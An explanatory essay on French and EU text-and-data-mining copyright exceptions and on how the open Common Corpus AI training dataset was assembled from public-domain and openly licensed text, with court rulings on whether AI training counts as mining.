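*Amendement no CE78* (Attard, Coronado and colleagues, 2016), proposed on 8 January 2016, would have added a mining exception for public research to the government's bill, "excluding any commercial purpose". It would have allowed digital copies from a lawful source and let people with lawful access to databases copy them. Its sponsors argued that mining differed from ordinary study only in its speed, and that large publishers were using contracts to restrict mining.

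The committee did not vote on the amendment because no one moved it, but most of its wording later became law. The amendment was almost identical to the text that the Conseil national du numérique had proposed, apart from an additional sentence requiring researchers to destroy any copies that an approved organisation did not keep. The two texts clearly share a source, though it is hard to tell who wrote the original.

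Article 38 of the Digital Republic Act, which *What is text and data mining?* reproduces in English, kept this additional sentence. It also narrowed the exception to texts and data "included in or associated with" scientific writings. A researcher at a public university could therefore count cities in journal articles for a non-commercial project, but a company could not, even if it subscribed to the same journals.

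The new limit also seems to have excluded newspapers. A historian who wanted to mine recent ones, which were still under copyright, would probably have needed the publishers' permission.

The article was also unclear about contracts. Attard had complained about publishers' contractual restrictions, but neither her amendment nor the final text declared them void, whereas the British exception explicitly did. A publisher could still have argued that a university had accepted a weekly download limit when it signed its subscription.

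### The missing decree

Under the Act, a government decree was to set the conditions for mining copyright works and the rules for storing and sharing the resulting files. The decree also had to name the organisations that could keep copies of databases after a project ended. Researchers had to destroy all other database copies.

This affects the last step of the city project. Until the government named an organisation, nobody was authorised to keep the articles taken from a database, and a colleague who doubted the count would have had to reassemble the corpus. The copyright half of the exception was uncertain from the beginning, since a cautious university could reasonably decide not to start mining until it knew the conditions. The decree could also have reduced the Act's other defects. *What is text and data mining?* recommended that it interpret "scientific texts" as broadly as possible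 and specify that the two French words for mining in article 38, *exploration* and *fouille*, meant the same thing.

The government never issued the decree. Langlais had campaigned for the French exception, but in his 2018 study, *Les robots sont-ils des lecteurs comme les autres ?*, he called it "a partly failed attempt" so far. He compared it with the exceptions in the United Kingdom and Germany, and with the United States, Japan and Canada, where he thought existing exceptions had in effect made the right to mine an extension of the right to read. He also thought the reforms had helped by requiring researchers who wanted to use an exception to agree on common standards and build shared infrastructure.

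### The 2019 directive

The European Commission proposed its own exception on 14 September 2016, three weeks before the French Act became law. It would let research organisations mine any work to which they had lawful access, even for commercial research, and no contract could prevent them. Publishers could protect the security of their systems, but only with measures that went no further than necessary. According to *What is text and data mining?*, the Commission had also considered leaving the matter to the industry, allowing only non-commercial research, or letting anyone mine.

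This became article 3 of the 2019 copyright directive. The article also covers cultural heritage institutions such as libraries and museums. During the negotiations, legislators added article 4, an exception for everyone else. It applies to mining for any purpose, including commercial ones, unless the rightsholder expressly reserves the right to mine the work. For material on the public web, the reservation should be machine-readable.

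| Rule | Who may mine | What they may mine | Purpose | Can the rightsholder refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French Act of 2016, article 38 | Nobody named, but aimed at public researchers | Scientific texts and associated data from a lawful source | Non-commercial public research | Not under the exception, but its conditions awaited a decree |
| EU directive of 2019, article 3 | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Works and databases to which they have lawful access | Scientific research | No |
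| EU directive of 2019, article 4 | Anyone | Works and databases to which they have lawful access | Any | Yes, by opting out |

Article 3 gave researchers most of what campaigners had demanded in their slogan. Article 4 was a compromise that let miners go ahead unless the publisher had objected, whereas a licensing system would have required them to get permission first. Maurel (2025) called this arrangement unprecedented for an exception and noted that the cultural industries had strongly criticised it. The CSPLA's report on bringing the directive into French law described article 4 as less fully developed than article 3.

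France adopted both exceptions by an ordinance of 24 November 2021. Kahn (2025) shows in *L'exception de fouille de textes et de données (FTD)* that the ordinance closely follows the directive's definition of mining, whereas article 38 had contained none. Maurel observed that this time the exceptions needed no decree. The research exception also extends beyond scientific writings, so a university historian can now mine recent newspapers to which the library subscribes. A company with the same subscription can also mine them, unless the newspaper has opted out.

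## From mining rights to legal AI training data

In 2023, Langlais gave a talk for Érudit, a Quebec platform for scholarly journals, that moved from text mining to ChatGPT. The talk, *Le potentiel de recherche inédit des corpus géants* ("The unprecedented research potential of giant corpora"), opened with Deschiens, a historian of the French press who tried to index his own collection in 1828. Deschiens gave up when he realised that the tables for its first two parts would fill 25 to 30 volumes. Optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns a picture of a page into text, eventually made such work possible. Langlais had used it in the Numapresse project, which identified thousands of reprints between newspapers in France and the French-speaking Americas in the 1850s and 1860s.

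Langlais still complained about copyright. He said the law outside Canada was fairly restrictive and made few exceptions for research, so heritage databases covered the late nineteenth century better than the late twentieth. His counterexample was Coalition Publica, a Canadian collection of about 20 billion words from journals and newspapers. It covered the whole twentieth century because Érudit and its partners had made agreements with rightsholders. French publishers had recommended much the same solution in 2014, when Langlais was campaigning for a copyright exception instead.

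The last part of the talk covered language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in very large amounts of text. Langlais described a race among AI companies for training text, with some corpora already above a trillion words. Little was known about the text behind ChatGPT, except that it clearly favoured English. Coalition Publica alone was as large as the born-digital French text in the main training collections. Researchers and libraries therefore held what he called a "strategic resource". This argument concerned who had the text and did not depend on whether training legally counted as mining.

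### Which texts qualify

Pleias, the company Langlais co-founded, trains language models for document processing. In March 2024 it released the first version of Common Corpus, an open dataset of 500 billion words of public domain text from libraries and archives. The company's announcement, *Releasing Common Corpus*, presented the dataset as evidence against most large AI companies' claim that they could not train models without copyrighted text.

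The team later included copyrighted works with open licences. For scientific articles, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Common Corpus* that they searched the OpenAlex catalogue and kept only those in the public domain or under two Creative Commons licences that allow commercial reuse, CC BY and CC BY-SA. A manuscript that a French researcher posts online under the 2016 Act does not qualify unless it also has such a licence. For software, they kept code with permissive licences.

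Old books and newspapers need more checking. Where the team could not rely on a library's own guarantee, it applied these rules:

- For authors from outside the United States, copyright must have expired seventy years after death. The team looked for missing dates of death in Wikidata, the database that Wikipedia's volunteers help to maintain.
- If the author is unknown, or the work is collective, as a newspaper is, it must date from before 1884. This allows seventy years for the author to live after publication and another seventy for the copyright to run out, counting back from 2024.
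- For American authors, ninety-five years must have passed since publication.

The team also assumes that scanning a work creates no new rights in it. Attard's 2013 bill contained a similar rule for faithful reproductions, but the French Parliament never adopted it. The EU introduced a version of the rule in article 14 of its 2019 copyright directive. Langlais and colleagues cite that article as one reason they could include 289,000 books from the National Library of France. However, article 14 covers only works of visual art. For scanned books, the team also relies on what it calls common practice among reusers such as Wikimedia Commons.

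Most documents come with a record of their source and licence, so users can remove any category they distrust.

### Correcting and filtering the text

In his 2023 talk, Langlais cited a study of software that finds names in old newspapers. OCR error rates below 2% had a negligible effect and rates below 5% a limited one, but above that the results became unreliable. He also described a new tool that estimated the quality of a scan by running a language detector on its text, on the reasoning that badly garbled French no longer looks like French. In a sample of 1,000 Coalition Publica documents, the worst were the oldest and those that libraries had probably scanned from microfilm.

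Langlais and colleagues use the same method in OCRoscope, which quickly sorts large collections by quality. A slower model, OCRerrcr, labels individual errors, and a third, OCRonos, corrects them. Segmentext separates titles, tables, page numbers and body text when the scan has lost the layout.

The team replaces phone numbers, email addresses and similar personal details with realistic fake ones. At first the software found phone numbers in only 55–60% of the texts that contained them, but custom search patterns raised this to 85%. The team also uses a classifier called Celadon to look for racist and otherwise harmful passages, which are a particular problem in the books and newspapers, most of which are more than eighty years old.

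### How much comes from the public domain

By November 2024 Common Corpus had grown to about 2 trillion tokens. The original figure of 500 billion counted words rather than tokens, and the latest version has about 1.09 trillion words, a little over twice as many. Old books and newspapers account for 550 billion of these words, so most of the growth came from other kinds of text.

| Collection | Tokens (billions) | Share | Main contents | Basis for reuse |
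|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Culture | 886 | 44% | Old books and newspapers | Expired copyright |
| Open Government | 407 | 20% | Patent, court, EU and financial documents | Described by the team as public domain |
| Open Code | 283 | 14% | Software | Permissive licences |
| Open Science | 281 | 14% | Articles and theses | Mostly CC BY |
| Open Web | 73 | 4% | Wikipedia, forums, video transcripts | Creative Commons licences |
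| Open Semantic | 68 | 3% | Facts from Wikidata | Waiver of rights |

The team also counts tokens by licence. Documents labelled "public domain" contain 1,139 billion tokens, or 57% of the corpus. The next nine labels, nearly all of them named open licences, account for 612 billion, or 31%. The remaining 12% is under rarer labels that the published list omits.

The two counts do not quite match. If everything in Open Culture is in the public domain, only about 250 billion other tokens are labelled public domain, but Open Government alone contains 407 billion, so some official documents must carry another licence. Even so, more than half of Common Corpus depends on the public domain, and 44% on expired copyright alone.

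English makes up 48% of the tokens and French 14%. This partly addresses Langlais's complaint about ChatGPT, though nearly 85% of the scientific documents are in English.

### Does this continue the earlier campaign?

Langlais's case for the public domain carries over easily to AI training data. He had wanted the law to stop institutions from claiming rights over old works, and his company, Pleias, now needs those works in bulk. Pleias also says it wants to build a "data commons" for AI, which recalls the language of SavoirsCom1, although many people in open-source software use similar terms.

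The mining campaign is harder to connect to Common Corpus, because using the corpus does not require a right to mine protected works. Its texts are either free of copyright or already licensed for reuse. France's 2016 mining exception would not have helped a company like Pleias either.

One explanation for the change of method is that a mining exception lets researchers copy and analyse protected texts but not publish them. Langlais and colleagues want to release the training data itself, and to do so legally "even without the provision of fair use". They list resources that disappeared after copyright complaints, including the Books3 collection, the Dutch model GEITje and a widely used mathematics test, and point out that nobody can now replicate the work that relied on them. Langlais could therefore still support a broad right to mine while building a corpus that does not rely on it, although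 this is an inference from the project's aims.

His views on copyright in AI training are clearest in the same paper. He and his colleagues write that developers have relied on fair use, that lawsuits are multiplying, and that legal uncertainty has held back open research. They do not argue that training on protected works is wrong in itself or that the law should forbid it.

There is less evidence of Langlais's views on the opt-out. The team cites an estimate that websites' terms of service now restrict 45% of C4, a well-known collection of web text. It objects that such restrictions also harm search engines and researchers who analyse content at scale, which is in keeping with his views in 2014. But it also adopts a set of good practices that he helped to write in 2025, one of which is to "follow and record preference signals", meaning statements by rightsholders about how others may use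 their work. He seems willing to respect refusals, though he regrets some of their effects. It is unclear whether he thinks article 4 of the 2019 directive strikes a fair balance.

### Uncertain rights and synthetic text

Common Corpus includes transcripts of about two million YouTube videos whose uploaders chose a CC BY licence, but that label can be wrong because an uploader may not own everything in a video. The corpus also includes annual reports that companies filed with the American financial regulator. Anyone can read these reports, but a company does not obviously give up its copyright by filing one. They make up only about 0.5% of the corpus, so the team could remove them without losing much data.

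Newspapers are a larger concern. The team's own cutoff for collective works is 1884, but the German newspaper collection it used runs to 1957, the American one to 1963 and the Europeana one to 1990. For the later newspapers, the team can rely on the libraries' assurances, which are probably sound in most cases but are not the same as checking each title. To its credit, the team has so far left out web pages that merely display a Creative Commons logo, because the licence may apply to one photograph and not to the text.

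CC BY and similar licences also require credit, which a chatbot trained on millions of articles does not normally give. This requirement would matter less if training counts as mining, because the developer may then not need the licence. Otherwise, a corpus that records its sources at least makes some form of credit possible.

Another objection concerns synthetic text, meaning text written by a model. The team built OCRonos on Llama 3, a model from Meta, which did not limit its training data to open works and has faced lawsuits from authors. OCRonos usually changes only the errors, but Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that on badly damaged pages it can act as "a synthetic rewriting tool", so parts of a nineteenth-century book may be a model's guess at the original text. The team also trained Celadon on two million examples that a model had labelled, though labels add no text to the corpus.

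The legal risk from this is probably small, since a corrected sentence from an old newspaper is unlikely to reproduce a protected book. Pleias can still say that it trains on open data, but it prepared some of that data with a model that others had trained on unlicensed work, which weakens the broader claim. To avoid this, it would have to correct the scans by hand or train a correction model from scratch on open data alone.

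### Can the models compete?

The team trained two models on Common Corpus, one with 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 1.2 billion. It compared them with models of roughly similar size, including Google's Gemma 3 and the American research model OLMo, and published these results in 2026:

| Test (% correct) | Pleias 350M | Gemma 3 270M | Pleias 1.2B | Gemma 3 1B | OLMo 1B |
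|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBLiMP: choose the grammatical sentence | 77.4 | 76.2 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 69.9 |
| XStoryCloze: choose the right ending to a story | 50.9 | 53.3 | 52.6 | 59.4 | 51.7 |
| XCOPA: choose the likelier cause or effect | 53.3 | 54.4 | 54.1 | 59.3 | 51.8 |

Langlais and colleagues call the performance comparable, which is fair for grammar but generous for the other two tests. On grammar, the smaller Pleias model also beat OLMo, which is about three times its size. On the other two tests, the larger Pleias model trailed Gemma by five to seven points. The smaller one did barely better on stories than the roughly 50% expected from guessing, since each question has two possible answers.

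The comparison cannot show how much the data is to blame, because the models also differ in design and in how much text their developers used. Quantity is certainly a limitation, since recent models such as Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, at least seven times as many as Common Corpus contains. The team accepts that the corpus alone is only large enough for small models. Pleias has therefore shown that a company can train a working multilingual model on open text, but not that such a model can match the leading ones.

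The Common Corpus team describes an "open data paradox", in which much of the text that anyone may reuse is hard to find online. Fewer than 2% of the pages in a sample of FineWeb, a large web collection, overlapped with Common Corpus, partly because the team concentrated on PDFs that web crawlers tend to miss.

### Is training a form of mining?

If training a model counts as text and data mining, developers in the EU may use protected works unless the rightsholder has opted out, and there is less legal need for a corpus like this one. Maurel (2026) noted that the 2019 directive does not mention artificial intelligence. Its definition of mining covers analysis done "in order to generate information". Training fits this definition in one sense, since the software extracts statistical patterns from text, but the trained model can also write new text and sometimes repeat its training text. The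 European Copyright Society (2025), a group of legal scholars, thought that the mining exception could cover some training operations but certainly not every stage of an AI system's life.

A German court made a similar distinction on 11 November 2025. GEMA, the country's music rights society, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court found that the models had memorised the lyrics and therefore contained copies of them. It accepted that the mining exception could cover copies made while preparing training data, but not copies that remained in the finished model. This was a first-instance judgment, and it does not bind courts elsewhere in the EU.

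*Like Company v Google* is the first case on generative AI before the EU's Court of Justice. A Hungarian publisher complains that Google used its news articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. According to the Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges on 3 November 2026 not to answer the questions about training. He saw no evidence that Google had trained on these articles, and he did not consider training an "online use" of press publications, which is what the publisher's right covers.

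Szpunar (2026) nevertheless wrote in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works, though he warned that some of his remarks on such hypothetical questions were provisional. His opinion does not necessarily conflict with the Munich judgment, because using a song to train a model is a separate act from keeping its words inside the model. He thought publishers could object if a chatbot that looks up articles as it answers recognisably reused an article's wording, but not if it only reported the facts. SavoirsCom1 had relied on the same distinction between expression and information when it defended mining in 2014. The opinion does not bind the Court, whose judges have only begun their deliberations.

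National legislators have taken different positions. Italy passed a law in September 2025 that places mining by AI models, including generative ones, under the existing exceptions (Euroconsumers, 2026). In France, an Assemblée nationale paper treats training as entirely outside the mining exception. The Sénat considered that generative AI had quickly overtaken the 2019 directive.

French senators responded with a bill, named after Laure Darcos, that would presume that AI providers had used cultural works. The Senate adopted it unanimously in April 2026, according to Satellifacts' *PPL IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). Burnod's *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (2026) reports that the Assembly's culture committee voted for a compromise amendment on 18 November. The next day, the deputies ran out of time before reaching the bill, as Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être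 examinée* (2026) confirms.

The bill is about proving that a company used a work, so it would not by itself decide whether the mining exception allows that use. *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece in Journal du Net, objects that companies would have to prove a negative, which is impossible, and that French AI would suffer. A developer that trained only on Common Corpus would be better placed than most because it could list its sources, but it would still have to convince a judge that the list was complete.

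Opt-outs also have practical problems. According to the law firm CMS, the European Commission sought evidence until 23 January 2026 on how rightsholders could express refusals that AI developers can reliably detect. Even if the Court agrees with Szpunar, developers who rely on article 4 will have to find and respect these refusals across millions of websites.
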